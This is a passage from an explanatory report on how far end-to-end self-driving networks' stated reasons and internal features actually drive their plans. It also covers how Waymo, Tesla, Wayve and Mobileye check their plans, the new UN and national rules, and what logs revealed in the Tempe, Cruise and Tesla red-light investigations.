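Because *x* appears in both steps, the model can ignore its own text and still drive well. The researchers replaced the text with an edited version, *T*, and measured how far the trajectory moved. A model may also react to harmless changes in wording, so they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

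$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

*D* is the average distance between two trajectories. The results in the table are in metres. The last column gives the full distance from the original trajectory when the model receives blank camera images. The ORION results come from DriveLM and the others from PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated by a template | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
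|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's trajectory moved more when the text was removed than when its meaning was changed, possibly because the model never trained with the text missing. Its high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that its reasons guide its driving. ORION's output barely changed when a rewritten sentence recommended a different manoeuvre.

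In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model evidently did not need the sentence to produce its trajectory. But rewriting the decision in the text moved the trajectory by an average of 0.64 m, and its endpoint by 2.09 m. A false sentence can therefore change where the car goes, even though the model's own sentence usually adds little to what it already has from the images.

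Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because the largest of these effects is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a strict standard, since a model without images has lost nearly everything it needs. A 2 m shift at the end of a path is also large in practice, wider than many cars.

The tested release of Alpamayo-R1 had not been trained with reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo-1.5 had. The two models otherwise share a design, so this training may explain why Alpamayo-1.5 reacts more strongly to all three changes of meaning. Its stated direction and its path agreed no better than Alpamayo-R1's, though the endpoint test may have missed an improvement.

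In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) also swapped contradictory reasons into Alpamayo-1.5, and the model's trajectory did not change. They tested only one scene, so the 349 recorded events in the PhysicalAI-AV test are better evidence. In an earlier study, discussed by Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained separate models with and without written reasoning. The models without it still planned well, so Song and colleagues suggested that the reasoning is a by-product. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to drive without writing reasons, but a model that writes them may still use them.

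### Changing the scene

A model's stated reason should also change when the scene does. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model's text had given as its reason from every camera image and ran the model again. The new text never treated the missing object as present, but the new trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first gave a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, the text gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason for nudging left, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

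The researchers chose an editing program that removes an object's shadow and reflections along with the object. This makes the edited images more realistic, but the test could not distinguish the two networks in the cyclist example, because both would stop moving left once the cyclist and the shadow had gone. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to remove only the shadow in one image and only the cyclist in another.

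*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) tested vision-language models by masking either an object that mattered to the driving decision or one that did not. The models changed their decisions about equally often in both cases, while people changed theirs only when the object mattered. A model that reacts to irrelevant objects is hard to predict in new scenes, even if its explanations sound sensible. The result may not apply to every kind of driving network. In Guo and colleagues' test, the plans of SparseDrive, which does not reason in text, depended mostly on relevant road users.

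Chembu and colleagues instead asked 13 models questions about causes. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk. The light affects the car now, and the pedestrian would affect it only by stepping out. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, although the general-purpose model it builds on had the top score. Formatting may explain part of the gap, because the researchers counted any answer their program could not parse as wrong.

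Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned trajectories (*r* = −0.1). How well a model discusses causes is therefore a poor guide to how closely it plans like a human driver, and vice versa.

### Causes without words

Researchers can also look for causes inside the network. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a network that plans a trajectory from one camera, the car's recent motion and a route command. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the planner's internal values as a small number of active features:

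$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}(W\tilde{x},\,k)\right)$$

*x̃* stands for the planner's internal values and *W* for learned weights. TopK keeps the *k* largest results, and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Because few features are active at once, each is more likely to have a meaning people can recognise.

The features fell into four groups, for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The planner receives the route command as an input, which makes it less impressive that these groups identified the command with 98.3% accuracy. The researchers attributed about a third of the variation in the features to the camera image, either alone or in combination with the other inputs.

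Two interventions provide stronger evidence. The researchers edited images to change a traffic light or add a stop sign, and particular features responded. They also raised or lowered single features by hand, and the planned path predictably shifted sideways, curved more or called for harder braking. An engineer could test the cyclist problem the same way. If one feature responds to the shadow alone, and raising it moves the path to the left, the shadow explanation has good support. This takes far more work than reading a sentence, and so far it has worked on a compact research model tested on recorded drives.

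### What supervisors do with a plan or a reason

A person supervising a car needs to foresee its failures, and a displayed path may help with an imminent one, but it would leave the supervisor little time to act. A four-second trajectory at 15 m/s covers 60 m. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 8 m/s², it travels about 37 m before stopping. That leaves roughly a second and a half to notice that the end of the displayed path runs into something.

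A correct reason can give a much earlier warning. Once Motional's safety driver saw from the explanation that the planner was not accounting for the cyclist, the driver justifiably trusted the planner less and was more careful around the cyclist on later approaches.

Kenny and colleagues also asked 120 people online to rate how far they agreed with the safety driver's first, mistaken guess about the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 5.46 out of 7 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them. MIT News reports that in online studies using scenes from Las Vegas, explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what a car would do.

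In a fourth event, CW-Net's explanation gave the wrong cause but still swayed participants. They apparently had no good way to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one, so the benefit depends on how often the explanations are correct. The sentences from a model like Alpamayo could be even more persuasive because they read like a driver's own account. A fair trial would show supervisors a recording that stops before the car acts and ask them whether the car is about to fail. Some supervisors would get the planned path, some a correct explanation, and some a plausible but false one. If false explanations raised confidence as much as correct ones, the display would be making supervisors trust the car without helping them supervise it.

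## Deployed vehicles, approvals and crash investigations

Motional let outside researchers work on its planner and publish their findings. For most cars in commercial service, outsiders must rely on what the maker chooses to describe. Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Mobileye have described their systems since mid-2025 in blog posts, talks and interviews.

| Company | Output | Readable information | Check during driving |
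|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Trajectory | Objects, their attributes, road layout | Separate layer that tests every proposed trajectory |
| Tesla | Next steering and acceleration | Objects, traffic lights, 3D scene and text, when engineers ask for them | Two computers that compare results |
| Wayve | "Motion", of an unspecified kind | "Safety map" of the traffic | Search for safe paths |
| Mobileye | Trajectory | Results of separate sensing and planning parts, plus a map | Fixed safety rules and redundant sensing |

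### Waymo's checking layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that engineers can train as a whole. Its parts exchange embeddings, which, much like UniAD's queries, are lists of learned numbers that people cannot read. The model also produces objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that ordinary programs can use. A decoder then generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer tests them.

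Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company wants a layer that tests every plan against physical limits and traffic law because a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands may fail in ways that nobody can explain. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that even the largest AI models make things up, and that a car cannot reload and try again. Waymo doesn't defend the classical modular stack either, because it found that a collection of small specialised modules became impossible to maintain.

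This is a good argument for checking trajectories, but it doesn't establish that Waymo's check is independent. Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so the layer may also need to be checked. The decoder that generates the trajectories also supplies signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, one error could corrupt both the plan and the check, as could happen in PARA-Drive. Outsiders cannot confirm how much the layer relies on the signals, how often it rejects a plan, or what the car does after a rejection. The SafetyNet paper, by contrast, reports how often that system's fallback was in control.

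### Tesla's two numbers

Tesla comes closest of the four to "end-to-end" in its narrowest sense. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) says the network takes in roughly two billion tokens, or units of data, for 30 seconds of driving and outputs two, one for the next steering action and one for the next acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, acknowledges that a network could learn the wrong link between so much input and so little output, such as braking because tree branches are shaking.

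In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) explains why Tesla gave up an earlier modular system, even though it was easier to debug. The interface between perception and planning lost information, and engineers could not write human judgement into cost functions. One video shows a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. The car detects that the oncoming lane is empty and uses it to drive around the puddle. To write a cost function for this case, a programmer would have to decide in advance how bad a puddle is compared with a few seconds on the wrong side of the road.

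The example supports learning this trade-off from human drivers, but a network could just as well learn to output a path around the puddle. A program could then check that the oncoming lane is clear for long enough.

Elluswamy's answer to the debugging problem is that the same network can also predict vehicles, traffic lights, road edges and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, and answer questions in words. If the car parks too close to another, engineers can check the reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the geometry. But he also says that only the control actions matter in the car. So, as with PARA-Drive's display, a correct outline of a van doesn't prove that the steering depended on it, and neither talk reports a test of this.

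A monitor that checks single steering commands would need to generate the images the cameras are about to record, and Tesla has built a simulator that does this. The simulator is a network that takes past images and an action and produces the next views from all eight cameras. The driving network responds to those views, and the cycle repeats. Engineers use the simulator to replay old failures. In one, an earlier version of the driving network passed too close to a pedestrian, and the newer version moves over sooner. With less computation, the simulator runs fast enough for a person to drive in it. Elluswamy presents it as a tool for testing and training, not as a check inside a moving car.

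Each car has two computers that run copies of the networks and cross-check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but it cannot detect an error that both copies make, such as misreading the same red light. Outsiders also cannot confirm whether a separate program limits the commands before they reach the wheels.

### Wayve and Mobileye

Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, says less about its output. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interviewer describes the system as a huge neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion, and chief executive Alex Kendall agrees. He does not say whether "motion" means a trajectory or control commands, so an outsider cannot tell which of the checks described earlier would apply.

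Kendall considers it naive to expect an intelligent machine to be so interpretable that someone could trace an outcome to a single line of code. Kendall also argues that adding a rule-based stack to an end-to-end network often combines the disadvantages of both, or merely adds cost. The Diffusion Planner and SafetyNet both did better with added rules, which counts somewhat against that argument.

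Norihiko Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's software produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unforeseen situations. Shirouzu doesn't explain whether the safety map can overrule the driving network or comes from the same network. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief at Nissan, which plans to sell cars with Wayve's software, calls it the most advanced system but finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions.

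Dickmann (2025), in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, gives an outside engineer's impressions of one morning's drive near Stuttgart. On a narrow street with parked cars, the test vehicle slowed early for an oncoming van, kept right and completed a tight left turn without forcing the van to brake hard. The drive, which took place in dry weather under human supervision, shows that the system can handle a difficult scene but not how often it fails.

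In *Compound AI* (2025), Mobileye argues for dividing driving into sensing, planning and acting, with one or more dedicated models for each, so that engineers can improve them independently. The company also uses several kinds of sensor, a map built from data that other cars collect, and the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It sees no need for a network to learn these rules. According to DVN's *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), Mobileye uses them to address planning errors, including misreading another driver's intentions.

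*Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes a fast part of the system that finds open lanes and computes trajectories, and a slower layer, still in development, that will interpret the wider situation. An outsider can recompute Mobileye's published following distance but cannot confirm the braking values a particular car uses, which heavily affect that distance. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety* page, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for driverless operation in May 2026. The certification is an outside review of the method and does not measure how a finished car drives.

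### Why crash rates cannot rank the designs

Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Elluswamy claims that Teslas are twice as safe with the company's driving software switched on as with a person driving with active safety features. These figures alone do not show that checked trajectories are safer than control commands.

The comparison between Waymo and Tesla fails because almost everything else differs. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar and use detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo operates in selected cities, while Tesla's customers drive wherever they like. The two companies also compare themselves with different human drivers.

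Human supervision may have the largest effect on reported crash rates. Suppose a network would crash once every 50,000 miles on its own, and an attentive driver prevents 95% of those crashes. The supervised car then crashes once per million miles. An unsupervised car with the same crash rate would have a driving system that is 20 times safer on its own. Supervisors can also switch the system off before a difficult junction, which removes the hardest miles from its record.

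Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end models should be faster to develop than conventional ones but declined to call either technology safer. A company could help show which design is safer by running both kinds of planner in the same cars, on the same roads and under the same supervision, and comparing their crash rates. None of the four companies' statements reports such a comparison.

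### A global regulation and its safety case

In June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), which cites the official announcement of 24 June. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports a wait of about a month, while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible working party, who expects January 2027. The later date is more credible because it comes from an official involved and fits the British government's forecast of early 2027. The regulation was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026.

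The forum adopted two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. The first is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The second also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, though the US government would still have to write it into national rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements of the Global Technical Regulation: a safety management system, a safety case, testing (in simulation, on tracks and on roads), and monitoring after the vehicles go into service. The UN Regulation's requirements are much the same.

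A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the drafters chose this approach over a single performance figure. The form of the case can vary with the design. The maker of a car that outputs trajectories might claim that the car always leaves 0.7 m beside a parked van. The evidence could be the runtime check's code, tests of that code, and measurements of how closely the car follows its plan. The maker would also have to show that perception finds parked vans reliably.

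The maker of a car that outputs only steering and acceleration could make the same claim, and might support it with thousands of simulated and real passes or with a command filter. An assessor can read the rule in the runtime check but has to judge whether the test passes cover enough different streets. The regulation accepts either kind of argument in principle. Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls it technology neutral, and its main requirements don't include a particular architecture or an explanation of individual decisions.

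Dickmann nevertheless expects explainability to raise the hardest questions for end-to-end systems in European approvals. The two views are compatible, because an authority may accept any architecture in principle and still find a safety case unconvincing if the manufacturer cannot explain why its car failed a test and why the fix should work in other situations.

Vehicles must also record and store safety-relevant data. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, requires time-stamped entries when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Those entries show whether the system or a person was driving, but not what the system had detected or which path it had planned. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the last round of changes to Regulation 185 also amended its recording specifications. The stored data will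 help investigators of a planning fault only if it includes detections and plans.

### European, British and American rules

The EU has had its own regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It requires the maker to document its safety concept, undergo an audit of its safety management, pass tests, and record and report data from vehicles in service. Like the UN text, it does not prescribe an architecture. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle regulations like this one.

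Britain's draft safety principles for automated vehicles leave out explainability, which the Department for Transport considered but judged better dealt with elsewhere in the rules. The department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. Ministers would use them to decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The department wants cars to match careful and competent human drivers and intends to judge this by the cars' behaviour. British driving examiners have already helped adapt their own assessment framework to automated vehicles.

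An examiner in a driving test of this kind sees only how the car moves, and so judges a control-command network and a modular stack in the same way. The network that responds to cyclists' shadows could pass the test on a sunny day.

The department also rejected a numerical crash target, partly because British fleets will be too small to prove that they meet one. A standard formula shows the scale of the problem. If serious crashes occur at a rate λ per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without any is

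$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate of serious crashes is below λ per mile takes about 3/λ miles of driving without a serious crash. For a rate of one per 10 million miles, that is about 30 million miles. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need six years, and the count would have to start again if a software update changed how the cars drive.

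The Department for Transport's summary of an earlier call for evidence, which drew 80 responses, records a complaint that the plans rely too heavily on manufacturers' documents, such as safety cases, with too little independent scrutiny. Britain's 2024 Automated Vehicles Act does give the government powers to demand data and sets up an independent investigation function. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full system to operate from the second half of 2027. Until then, companies run trials and pilots. Wayve's first rides on Uber's London service, in September 2026, had a licensed driver on board to supervise, IoT Insider reports.

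A company needs no federal approval to put an automated car on US roads if the car meets the ordinary safety standards. Once the car is on the road, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand information, investigate suspected defects and order recalls.

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is engaged or shortly after it disengages. The version that took effect in June 2025 sets a five-day deadline for the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. It covers driverless cars and, with narrower criteria, systems that a driver must supervise. The report form has fields for the vehicle, its software version, its speed, the road, the damage, and which other records exist, such as video. It does not require the planned trajectory or an explanation. A company may ask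 NHTSA to keep its written description of the crash confidential, as Tesla has done.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes to find their causes. It can compel companies to provide records but cannot order a recall. Stewarts, a British law firm, notes that the NTSB is currently investigating Waymo vehicles that illegally passed stationary school buses. A layer that tests every trajectory against traffic law should reject such a pass. Either the rule was missing or wrong, the car failed to recognise the bus or its signals, or the rejection had no effect. Investigators could tell which of these happened from logs of the detected objects and the layer's decisions, but not from Waymo's public descriptions.

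### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was running a modular driving system that was still under development, with a human operator behind the wheel. Because the system logged each module's output, the NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

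| Seconds before impact | Object classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The detection times showed that the sensors had picked up Herzberg, and the classifications and predicted paths explained why the car kept going. Whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

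The author calculated the distances in this paragraph. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and was roughly 51 m from the object when the software first classified it as a bicycle. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in 28 m. When the software first placed the object partly in the car's path, only about 29 m remained, so the car had lost almost all its spare stopping distance while the prediction was wrong.

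The log also showed that the car did not brake hard even then because Uber's software held back emergency action for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact. Phone records and video from inside the car showed that the operator did not step in because they had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

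A log of only speed and steering would have shown investigators a car driving steadily until the last fifth of a second before the crash. A sensor that detected nothing, a wrong prediction or blocked braking could equally have produced that record. Even the full log shows when the classifier switched from "vehicle" to "other", but not what in the sensor data caused the switch.

### San Francisco, 2023

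On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

The crucial record was the software's classification of the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, but with a person underneath it should have stayed where it was. Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles, identifies this fault in the collision-detection software. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data for Cruise, also found that a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view, although the software was not tracking her when the car moved off. Investigators could therefore use the video to check whether the information was available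 and the object log to check whether the planner had it.

A trajectory check would probably have passed the second movement, because the path to the kerb was short, slow and clear of every object the car was tracking. The car needed a rule against moving after any collision until it had located the person.

The case also shows that a record helps an authority only if the company discloses it. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, saying that Cruise had initially shown it video only up to the first stop. A law firm's review for Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its crash reports had left out the dragging.

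### Teslas at red lights, 2025

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into the driving software in about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles. The opening document cites 18 complaints and one media report about cars that failed to stop or stay stopped at red lights, or failed to detect and display the signal correctly. It also cites six crashes in which a car drove into a junction against a red light, four of them with injuries. Other reports described cars entering oncoming lanes. In each case, a driver was responsible for supervising the software.

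The crash reports recorded whether the software was engaged, which a witness could not see from outside, but not why the cars proceeded. In a modular stack, an investigator would look up the traffic-light message that reached the planner. In Tesla's network, the signal on the driver's screen comes from an auxiliary output. If the screen showed green, the network probably misread the light. If it showed red, the steering and acceleration may have depended on something else in the image, such as the car alongside starting to move.

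Several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA worked with the state's transport authority and police to test whether the problem could be repeated there. According to the opening document, Tesla had since acted to fix the problem at that junction. Repeating the drive established a fault without requiring access to the network, much as removing the traffic cone did in Motional's test.

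To learn whether the same fault could appear at other junctions, investigators would need to know what about this one caused the software's error. In a simulator or on a closed track, they could change one signal head, the lane markings or the traffic alongside, and see which change made the car stop.
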